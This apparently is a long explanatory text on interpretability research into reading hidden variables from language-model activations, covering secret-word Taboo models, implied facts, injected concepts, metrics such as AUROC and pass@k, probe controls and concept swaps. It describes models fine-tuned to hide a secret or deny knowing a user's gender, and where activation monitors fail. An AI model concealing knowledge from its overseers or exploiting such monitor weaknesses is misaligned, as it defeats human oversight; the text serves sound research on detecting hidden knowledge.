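Two-hop questions rely on the model to compute the hidden variable, so researchers have to discard every question where it may not have done so. Some researchers therefore plant the variable themselves. They train a model to keep a secret, train it on data that imply a fact without stating it, add a pattern to its activations, or tell it to hold something in mind.

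| Method | What the researchers know | What they still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Which word the training conversations describe | Whether the model represents the word at a given moment |
| Fact implied by training data | Which fact the data imply | Whether the model has inferred it |
| Injected concept | What they added, where and how strongly | Which concept the added pattern carries |
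| Instruction to hold something in mind | What they told the model to think about | Whether the model complied |

### A word the model may not say

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play this game, each with its own secret word, such as "smile". Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user never guesses correctly. The secret word never appears in these conversations, so the fine-tuned model has to infer it from the hints.

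Every secret word is a single token, which suits the logit lens. The researchers used ten different prompts to ask each model for hints, applied the logit lens at layer 32 to each token of the reply, and averaged the probabilities. They ignored words that the model had written. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a few recurring patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

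| Method | Correct guesses | Models whose word it found at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with "My secret word is", before any hints | 2.0% | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 57.5% | 70% |
| Second model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 16.5% | 35% |
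| Logit lens, five guesses | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 12% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 35% | 55% |

With one guess each, the second model did much better than the lens or the sparse autoencoder, even though it read only the hints. The output doesn't contain the secret word, but a monitor could also guess it from the hints.

A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), checked for this by having a small model guess the secret word from a hint, either alone or with the top tokens from the logit lens. The small model was right 42.1% of the time with the hint alone and 84.0% with the hint and tokens. When the tokens came from the original Gemma, which had no secret, it was right only 19.4% of the time. The useful information therefore came from the fine-tuned model's activations.

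The lens did much worse when users demanded the secret word outright. The model usually refused, and the small model guessed the word in 4.1% of cases with the lens and 1.1% without it. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without representing the word. So a monitor that reports nothing during a refusal may be right, even though the researchers know the model was trained on "gold".

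A model could also give good hints without representing the word. It could have learned to mention Olympic medals and wedding rings without connecting them to "gold". The results for replies starting with "My secret word is" fit this, because the model usually completed the sentence correctly only after it had written several hints, from which it could have worked out the answer. But fine-tuning also suppresses the secret word as an output, which could explain the failures before the game. In the follow-up, this method worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

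The follow-up also contains a variable that is harder to guess from the text. The researchers fine-tuned one model to answer as if every user were a woman and another as if every user were a man. For example, when asked how much iron the user needs, the first model recommends 18 mg a day and the second 8 mg. Both deny knowing the user's gender. On everyday questions where gender rarely matters, the small model guessed the gender correctly 51.8% of the time from the text, barely above chance, and 85.4% with descriptions from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers averaged scores over both fine-tuned models because a monitor that always reported "woman" would get a perfect score on the first.

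### A city known only by its distances

A model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities with code names, such as 16,900 km between Sydney and "City 50337". Each distance places City 50337 on a circle around a known city. Two circles generally cross at two points, and a third distance determines which one is the city, in this case Paris.

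The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't copy the location of a close neighbour. They also added noise, so that the distances wouldn't exactly match any the model had memorised. After about 5,000 examples for each of five unknown cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a food commonly eaten there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. This is a two-hop question with the country as the bridge entity, and the model had to infer the first hop.

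A fine-tuned model could recall individual distances and work out the city only when someone asks. To test whether this was likely, the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into a model's prompt without fine-tuning it on them. This model essentially failed to work out the city, so the fine-tuned models probably did so during training.

The distances determine the city, but the model can predict more distances without identifying it. It could store the right coordinates without connecting them to anything it knows about Paris. Researchers need a correct answer about the city's name or food to show that the model has made the connection, so they have to filter these questions much as they filter questions about invented facts.

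Even a model that answers correctly may represent the city in an unfamiliar way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Gemma 3 12B, along with a similar task in which the model must identify a mathematical function from its inputs and outputs. They fine-tuned the model by training a small add-on in a single layer, leaving the original weights unchanged. In both tasks, the add-on contributed nearly the same pattern at every token they checked, including in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

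The logit lens showed nothing recognisable in these patterns. For the functions, Wang and colleagues also trained patterns directly and compared them with the difference between the model's activations on the function's real name and on its code name. The trained patterns had little in common with this difference, and repeating the training with a different random seed produced another pattern. Adding the difference itself also worked in early layers, so quite different patterns can lead the model to the same answers. Later layers may convert them into a more familiar form, but a monitor that reads the layer with the add-on could miss the concept for reasons that wouldn't apply to a concept the model had learned in the usual way.

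### A trace that is always there

Fine-tuning can also make a planted variable too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including six that play Taboo. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

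$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,j}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token position and $\ell$ is the middle layer. Although the web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, when the researchers decoded the average difference with Patchscopes, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were related to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. An AI agent that received these tokens, along with text generated by adding the difference to the model's activations, identified the broad topic for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39% after up to 50 exchanges.

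Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When they removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

The trace can include the secret word itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 secret-word versions of each of four open models, applying NLAs to the differences between their activations and those of the original models. The NLAs named the secret word most often at tokens before the user's message, where activations can't depend on what the user writes. This is evidence that fine-tuning teaches the models the word and not just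 a set of hints. But finding a word that is in the activations before anyone asks for a hint doesn't show that a monitor could catch a concept that comes and goes, such as a suspicion of being tested.

Some of the hits were also spurious. The NLAs often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the model's secret word was. Blasi Núñez and colleagues noticed this because they had checked each model's descriptions for all the other models' secret words. A researcher with only the "book" model would have counted the mentions of "book" as successes.

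Both experiments compared a fine-tuned model with its original, which makes a constant trace easier to isolate than when a monitor reads only one model. But the problem affects single-model readings too. In an earlier draft of their follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. They later wrote that this made the methods that read activations "unrealistically effective" on the secret words. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data as data that introduced the secret.

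Adding unrelated data seems to be a good remedy. In experiments with models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues found that the trace became much weaker when they added a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. When the amounts were equal, no agent's average score was above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

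Even with the remedy, a planted secret isn't equivalent to a concept that a model learns in ordinary training. Broad training on conversations left little or no detectable trace in the same tests. Researchers who score monitors on secret words, as Bauer and colleagues did with activation oracles, should therefore expect lower scores on concepts that developers didn't plant.

### Adding a concept to the activations

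Researchers can avoid fine-tuning by adding a concept during a forward pass. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the concept vector for a word such as "dust" comes from the prompt "Tell me about dust". Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply and subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{dust}} = h_\ell(\text{dust}) - \text{average}\; h_\ell(\text{other words})$$

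The next step is to add this vector at the same layer while the model processes a different prompt:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{\text{dust}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added vector. The researcher knows which vector was added, at which layer and tokens, and can run the same prompt without it as a negative example. The researcher could also measure a monitor's sensitivity by lowering $\alpha$ until the monitor stops reporting the concept.

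Lindsey used the method to test a model's reports about itself. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked the model whether it noticed one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the detections.

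The method guarantees that the vector is present, but "dust" may not describe it completely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits vectors made in this way into two parts, one built from up to 16 of the token directions that the Jacobian lens uses, and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, swapping in another item using only this part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% using only the remainder. Most of a vector labeled "dust" is thus in a form that the model doesn't readily put into words, and a monitor could describe much of it correctly without mentioning dust.

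Researchers can instead inject the direction that the lens itself uses for the token "dust". But if they then test the same lens at the same layer, the test is circular. Write $d$ for this direction. The lens scores "dust" by the inner product of $d$ with the activation, leaving aside a rescaling, so the injection changes the score by

$$\langle d,\, h_\ell + \alpha d\rangle - \langle d,\, h_\ell\rangle = \alpha \lVert d\rVert^2$$

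The score rises by this amount whether or not the model uses the concept. For a fair test, researchers need a vector from an independent source, or at least a reading from a later layer, after the model has processed the addition.

Injected concepts are also unusually strong and isolated. Opus 4.1 detected injections most often at strengths of 2 and 4. A strength of 1 would reproduce the difference made by directly asking the model to talk about the word. Lindsey also added the vector at every token of the reply. At higher strengths, the concept could dominate the reply, as when the model reported a faint speck of dust as though it could see one. At lower strengths, the model often reported nothing.

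By contrast, when a model works out that a spider spins webs, the spider representation comes from the model's own computation and appears alongside related ones, such as webs and legs. A monitor that detects strong injections may still miss this representation. Lindsey warns that injection puts models in an unnatural setting and that it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary use.

### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

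Researchers can also tell a model what to think about. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" near the top.

In another version, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then the answer, "seven". This version is more useful for scoring because the expression has one correct intermediate value and one correct result. With citrus fruits, the model could just as well have thought of limes, so the answer key has to list every acceptable fruit.

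The representations in these experiments come from the model's own computation, which makes them more natural than an injected vector. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, they fade before the last layer, as Lindsey found in similar experiments, so the model can represent a concept without being about to say it. But they still differ from the spider representation, because the lens also showed words such as "thinking" and "imagery", so the model seemed to represent the act of imagining as well as the fruit. The fruit also has no role in copying the sentence, whereas the model needs the spider to get the number of legs.

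So the output also can't confirm that the model followed the instruction. A correct answer to a two-hop question is evidence that the model computed the bridge entity, but a model can copy a sentence correctly whether or not it thought of oranges. If a monitor finds nothing, either the monitor or the model may have failed. The target appeared in the lens more often in larger Claude models, which could mean that they are better at the mental task or that the lens works better on them.

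A positive reading is also ambiguous, because mentioning a concept can make the model represent it, even in an instruction to ignore it. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear often do. Gurnee and colleagues found that "Don't think about" suppressed a concept less than "ignore" did, and that just mentioning a concept could make the model represent it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. If the prompt contains the word "aquariums" and a monitor detects that concept, the word alone may have caused the reading, even if the model isn't following the instruction.

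Lindsey's control prompts suggest that instructions have some effect of their own. Opus 4.1 represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference was much smaller or absent when the sentences only mentioned the word, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". Researchers can also reduce the problem by using calculations, since a prompt with 3² − 2 contains neither "nine" nor "seven". They would still need a control prompt that mentions the expression without asking the model to evaluate it, because the model might work it out anyway.

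## Measuring whether a concept can be read from activations

Even when the value of a hidden variable is known, researchers still have to turn a monitor's readings into a score. A probe gives a number for one concept and a lens gives a ranked list of tokens, so they need different scores. In both cases, the details of the scoring can change which monitor looks best.

### Scoring a yes-or-no reading

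Suppose we test a spider probe on activations from 100 prompts whose hidden variable is a spider and 900 whose hidden variable is another animal. The probe's accuracy is the share of prompts it classifies correctly. A probe that always outputs "no" would be 90% accurate here, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know how common the concept is in the test.

Accuracy also depends on how high the probe's score has to be to count as a "yes". The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

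$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Here $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose monitor A scores every spider prompt above 90% of the non-spider prompts and below the other 10%, while monitor B scores 80% of the spider prompts above all the non-spider prompts and scatters the other 20% at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. But if we set the threshold so that only 1% of the non-spider prompts cause a false alarm, monitor A detects none of the spider prompts and monitor B detects about 80% of them.

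The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the more informative score for a monitor that will read many activations, few of which involve the concept. But measuring it requires many negative examples. With 900, a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to nine false alarms, and we couldn't reliably measure a 0.1% rate.

### Scoring a ranked list

For a lens, the usual score is pass@k, the share of known intermediates that appear among the monitor's top $k$ tokens. (In coding and reasoning benchmarks, the same name refers to success within $k$ attempts.) If the right token has rank $r_i$ on item $i$ of $n$, then

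$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{\text{number of items with } r_i \le k}{n}$$

Suppose that on five items the lens ranks the right token 1st, 1st, 3rd, 12th and beyond 100th. Pass@1 is 0.4 because the right token is ranked first on two of the five. Pass@10 is 0.6 and pass@100 is 0.8.

To get a single number, researchers can plot pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the right token first scores 1. The logarithm gives the step from 1 to 10 the same weight as the step from 10 to 100. An item with rank $r$ counts from $k = r$ onwards, so for $k$ from 1 to 100 it contributes $1 - \log r / \log 100$, or nothing if its rank is beyond 100. The area in our example is

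$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.761 + 0.460 + 0}{5} \approx 0.64$$

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the median rank, which would be 3 here. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation, uses the harmonic mean, which would be about 2.1. If the fourth item dropped from 12th to 100th place, the area would fall to 0.55, but the median would stay at 3 and the harmonic mean at about 2.1. The harmonic mean mostly reflects how often the lens puts the right token at or near the top.

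### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe that names animals might be trained on many activations from the phrase "the animal that spins webs", each labeled "spider". It could learn to recognise the phrase and output the label, even if the model had never inferred which animal the phrase describes. High accuracy would then show only that the probe had learned the task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, called selectivity. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control task, they randomly gave each word one of the same 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's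 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by only a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but it was far better at memorizing arbitrary tags. The network often labeled a singular name as plural if it ended in "s", as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two clues, that the word was a name and that it looked plural, into a category that ELMo may not have represented.

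Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can memorize which tag usually goes with each word.

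For the animal probe, an equivalent control would assign a random animal to each description. This works only if the same descriptions appear in training and testing. Researchers can also test the probe on descriptions left out of its training data, where memorised pairs do not help.

Later work questioned whether the control measures only the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe learned random tags with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't help with a random task. They can help at least by identifying the word, since each random tag depends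 on the word's identity. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect information in the activations.

Subtracting accuracies also doesn't work for probes that estimate a quantity, such as a year. For these, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead:

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

A probe for birth years scores 0.8 if its average error is 6 years when trained on the correct labels and 30 years when trained on shuffled labels.

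A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they had learned more than the position.

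### Three lenses on six sets of prompts

The lenses aren't trained on concept labels, so they can't memorise them. To compare the lenses, the appendix of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses six sets of prompts. Each prompt has a known intermediate that is a single token, doesn't appear in the input and differs from the predicted output. The researchers chose one token position per prompt and counted the intermediate as found if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They computed the area under the pass@k curve.

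| Prompt set | What the lens has to find | Lead of the Jacobian lens over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The bridge entity | Modest |
| Association | A concept that the text suggests | Modest |
| Multilingual | A concept behind an answer in another language | Substantial |
| Order of operations | An intermediate result in arithmetic | Substantial |
| Poetry | The planned rhyme | Substantial |
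| Typo | The word that a misspelling stands for | Substantial |

The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. One two-hop prompt shows why. The Jacobian lens's top-ranked word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" in successively later layers. The tuned lens ranked the answer, "red", first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. It still listed "Mars" at some layers, but lower down, so it would do better with a large $k$ than with a small one.

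The tuned lens detected almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. The next token at the chosen position was a full stop in one set and a line break in the other, so a lens that predicts the next token will return punctuation.

The ranking reverses if we instead score the lenses on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is the best of the three at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is the worst through most of the network. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* used this kind of score on 60 prompts, and the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. That result doesn't contradict the first comparison, which was designed so that the next token was the wrong answer.

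Attempts to repeat the comparison on other models have given mixed results. The invited review tested Qwen 3.6 27B with newly written prompts and replicated the multilingual and typo results, but not the poetry and arithmetic results. The reviewer thinks experimental error or the weaker model could explain the failures.

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on four of the six kinds of task and on a fifth kind in which the model handles two tasks at once. It gives detailed results for five of the models. In three of these, the logit lens had a higher average score than the Jacobian lens, for example 23.0% against 18.5% in Gemma 3 12B, but the Jacobian lens scored higher on multihop questions in all five. The paper's own method, which runs an activation through the remaining layers while blocking attention to other tokens, had the highest average score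 in four of the five.

They also found that an even simpler tool, which compares an activation with the model's input embeddings, scored 82% and 89% on the typo task in two models. This was far above every other method, although the tool scored under 20% on all the other tasks in those models. The result suggests that the intended word can stay close to the form of an input token, in which case finding it is weak evidence that a lens can read the results of reasoning.

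### 21, then 42, then 49

The prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has two hidden variables, 21 and 42. The final result, 49, is the output, so detecting it doesn't count toward a monitor's score.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Opus 4.5 and found none of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 in roughly the first third of the network. The numbers then rose in the lens's ranking together and separated at around 71% of the model's depth. The lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and finally 49. Changing the activations at these depths confirmed that the model used the intermediate results in this order.

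A model could also solve the task by multiplying out the brackets and adding 8 and 34 to get 42, without ever computing 21. But 21 appears before 42, which suggests that Opus 4.5 took the expected route here.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Only one number can rank first at each layer, so scoring a single layer would detect at most one of the two hidden variables at $k = 1$. Counting a hit at any layer detects both. A large $k$ would obscure the order, because all three numbers were rising through the list before they separated. The exact gap is also uncertain, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers and eight percentage points is about two layers.

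A scorer might not be able to look for "21" in another model. As the invited review points out, many models split numbers into separate digits, so no single token stands for 21.

### Layer and token position

The choice of layer can favour one lens over another. On the spider prompt that the *J-Space* tutorial ran on Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian lens ranked the spider concept first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. If we accept a hit at any layer, both lenses pass. If we read only layer 22, the logit lens fails. If we average pass@1 over all 34 layers, the Jacobian lens scores only about 9% (three of 34), even though it found the concept.

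Banayeeanzade and colleagues averaged over layers instead of accepting a hit at any layer, which probably explains part of the disagreement between the two comparisons. A lens scores higher on their average if it shows the concept over a wide range of layers. They also report how early a concept appears, measured as the first layer at which it is among the top ten tokens, as a percentage of the model's depth.

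Counting a readout from any layer as a success can hide a real difference between lenses. According to the invited review, the Jacobian lens scored only slightly better than the logit lens when its creators restricted it to effects on the current token, although they found it noticeably better in earlier layers. Intermediates probably remain in the activations until late layers, where the logit lens also works, so both lenses get credit.

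Checking the top $k$ tokens at every layer also gives a lens many chances to list the right one. With $k = 10$ and 34 layers, it can list up to 340 different tokens at one position. Choosing the layer that scores best on the test items can also inflate the result, because that layer may have done well partly by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate items or fixing it beforehand. *U-Space*, which uses the Jacobian lens to study uncertainty, always reads at two-thirds of the model's depth, such as layer 40 of 60.

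The same applies to token positions. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, probes and the Jacobian lens both gave their strongest results at the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

### Synonyms and longer words

When the expected answer is "spider", a scorer must decide whether "Spiders" or "arachnid" also counts. In the replication on Qwen, the association scores looked poor because the answer key allowed only one word per prompt. The reviewer read some of the outputs, found related words ranked much higher, and considered the replication a success. The reviewer may well be right, but it is easy to be generous when judging answers after seeing them, so it is safer to write down the accepted words first.

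The word list can matter more than the choice of monitor. When *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* read the Jacobian lens with a word list from Anthropic, the median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance. With an extended list and the same model and lens, it was 0.717.

When the word for a concept is longer than one token, the scorer also has to decide whether a fragment counts. Barez and colleagues note that if a lens shows only "photo", the model may be representing photoperiodism (the response of organisms to day length) or another word that starts the same way.

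Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens and the template lens on 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token intermediates, but its performance dropped sharply as the intermediates got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens, which has a direction for each whole word, performed about equally well at all lengths. On single-token words, it was slightly worse than the Jacobian lens in this test and slightly better on another set of 50 prompts. Which lens scores higher may therefore depend on how many multi-token words the test contains.

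A concept's rank also depends on the length of the candidate list. The template lens for Qwen3.6-27B in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, an open collection of fitted lenses, ranks 13,174 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand". A token lens for Gemma 3 4B ranks about 262,000 tokens, many of them fragments or spelling variants. Tenth place is easier to reach on the shorter list, so researchers should compare lenses on the same candidates where they can.

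### Choosing the negatives

A probe's score depends heavily on the negative examples. Suppose a probe meant to detect spiders actually detects animals in general. Its AUROC is 1 if all the negatives are about tax law, 0.5 if they are all about other animals, and 0.75 if they are an even mix of the two. The best negatives are prompts with the same wording as the spider prompts but a different animal, because little else differs between the two sets.

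Pass@k doesn't use negatives, so it can't penalise a lens for listing a concept where it doesn't belong. Gurnee and colleagues filtered out a small set of words that ranked near the top of the template lens on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. The invited review also predicts that the Jacobian lens will produce many false positives and calls for data on how often this happens.

Researchers can check for this by scoring the same lists against a shuffled answer key, for example by looking for "ant" in the readings from the spider prompt. If pass@10 is 0.6 with the correct key and 0.5 with the shuffled one, the lens is mostly listing animals regardless of the prompt. If the shuffled score is close to zero, the lens's hits are specific to the prompt.

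## Testing whether the model uses the concept that is read

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept that a monitor has read by changing the concept's representation during the forward pass and observing how this affects the answer. Two-hop questions suit this test because researchers can predict what the new answer should be.

### Removing, copying and swapping

Ablation removes a concept from an activation. If $d$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

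$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \langle h_\ell, d\rangle\, d$$

If the model needs the spider to answer, removing it should make "8" less likely.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. For example, researchers could run the model on "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", record the activation at one layer and token position, and insert it at the same place in the spider prompt. If the answer changes from 8 to 6, something in that activation affects the answer. But the inserted activation contains everything the model represented there, which by that layer may include the answer 6 as well as the bee.

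A swap changes less. It exchanges the strengths of two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. In the version from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the Jacobian lens's directions for "spider" and "ant":

$$c = V^{+} h_\ell, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Applying it to the activation gives $c$, which holds the amount of each direction in the activation, even if the two directions overlap, and $\sigma$ swaps these two amounts. For example, suppose the activation is (5, 1, 7), the spider direction is (1, 0, 0) and the ant direction is (0, 1, 0). Then $c$ is (5, 1), the swapped version is (1, 5), and the edited activation is (1, 5, 7).

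Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6" by making this edit at every token position of the spider prompt.

### Why the exact answer matters

If a model stops answering "8" after an ablation, the ablation may have removed the spider concept or simply disrupted the model's processing. A swap tests a more specific prediction, the answer "6", which disruption alone is unlikely to produce.

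*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* compares the two kinds of edit in 2,400 trials on each of five open models. Each trial uses a pair of questions that ask for the same relation but have different hidden concepts. The table shows how often each concept's answer was among the top ten outputs of Llama 3.3 70B after an edit based on the Jacobian lens.

| Edit | Answer for the new concept | Answer for the old concept |
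|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| Only add the new concept | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| Only remove the old concept | 5.4% | 41.7% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 1.7% | 92.7% |

Removing the old concept often pushed out its answer but rarely brought in the new one. The random edit did neither, so the effect of the full replacement depends on which direction the researchers add. In the other four models, the full replacement brought the new answer into the top ten in 28% to 49% of trials. This criterion is more lenient than requiring the new answer to come first.

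Arithmetic lets researchers predict the exact answer a swap should produce. On the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", Gurnee and colleagues replaced one of Sonnet 4.5's intermediate results with 63. Replacing 42 changed the model's top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers because different steps remained, so the swap can't have worked by pushing the model towards one fixed output. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also produced 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition in a form the lens doesn't show.

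Edits are harder to grade when there is no exact prediction. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), edits along Jacobian lens directions corrected 11 answers from Minerva-7B, an open model, while edits along control directions corrected none. But the automatic grader also counted as corrections some answers that were already right before the edit, that named the right entity in a false statement, or that had got worse. The spider swap has an exact prediction, so a program only has to check whether the model outputs "6".

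### How often swaps succeed

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the hidden concept with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the answer for the new concept became the model's top output. This happened in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 70% runs from about 56% to 81%, so the difference between Haiku and the larger models is uncertain.

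A swap might succeed only because the lens's direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6", so that swapping in the animal also inserts the answer. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits worked. If the animal swap worked only because it contained the answer, both edits should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier (the median over successful trials), which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

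*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne to explain why this control matters. A model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer. The reviewer finds the timing result persuasive for the Claude models but got a different result on Qwen 3.6 27B. There, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the hidden concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris.

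Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated many of the interventions on the same Qwen model. Their two-hop swaps succeeded in 52% of trials, even though the model answered only 63% of the questions correctly without an edit. This supports the original result, but a success rate alone doesn't settle the reviewer's objection. That requires comparing swaps of the hidden concept with swaps of the answer for each set of questions.

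Whether a swap succeeds also depends on the type of concept. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that named a concept and asked for one of several facts about it, such as the capital, language or continent of France. They made the same swap regardless of which fact the prompt asked for. The correct answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials overall, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of 48 for number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For the number words, the model may not have used the representation that the lens reads, or the lens may have had the wrong direction for the number.

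### The small part of a representation that changes the answer

These swaps use the lens's directions. To see how much of a concept's effect the lens captures, Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each hidden concept without the lens. For China, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the hidden concepts.

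They split each of these directions into a lens-aligned part, made up of at most 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The lens-aligned part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. They then ran swaps with each part separately on 90 two-hop questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 60% |
| The lens-aligned part of the independent direction | 61% |
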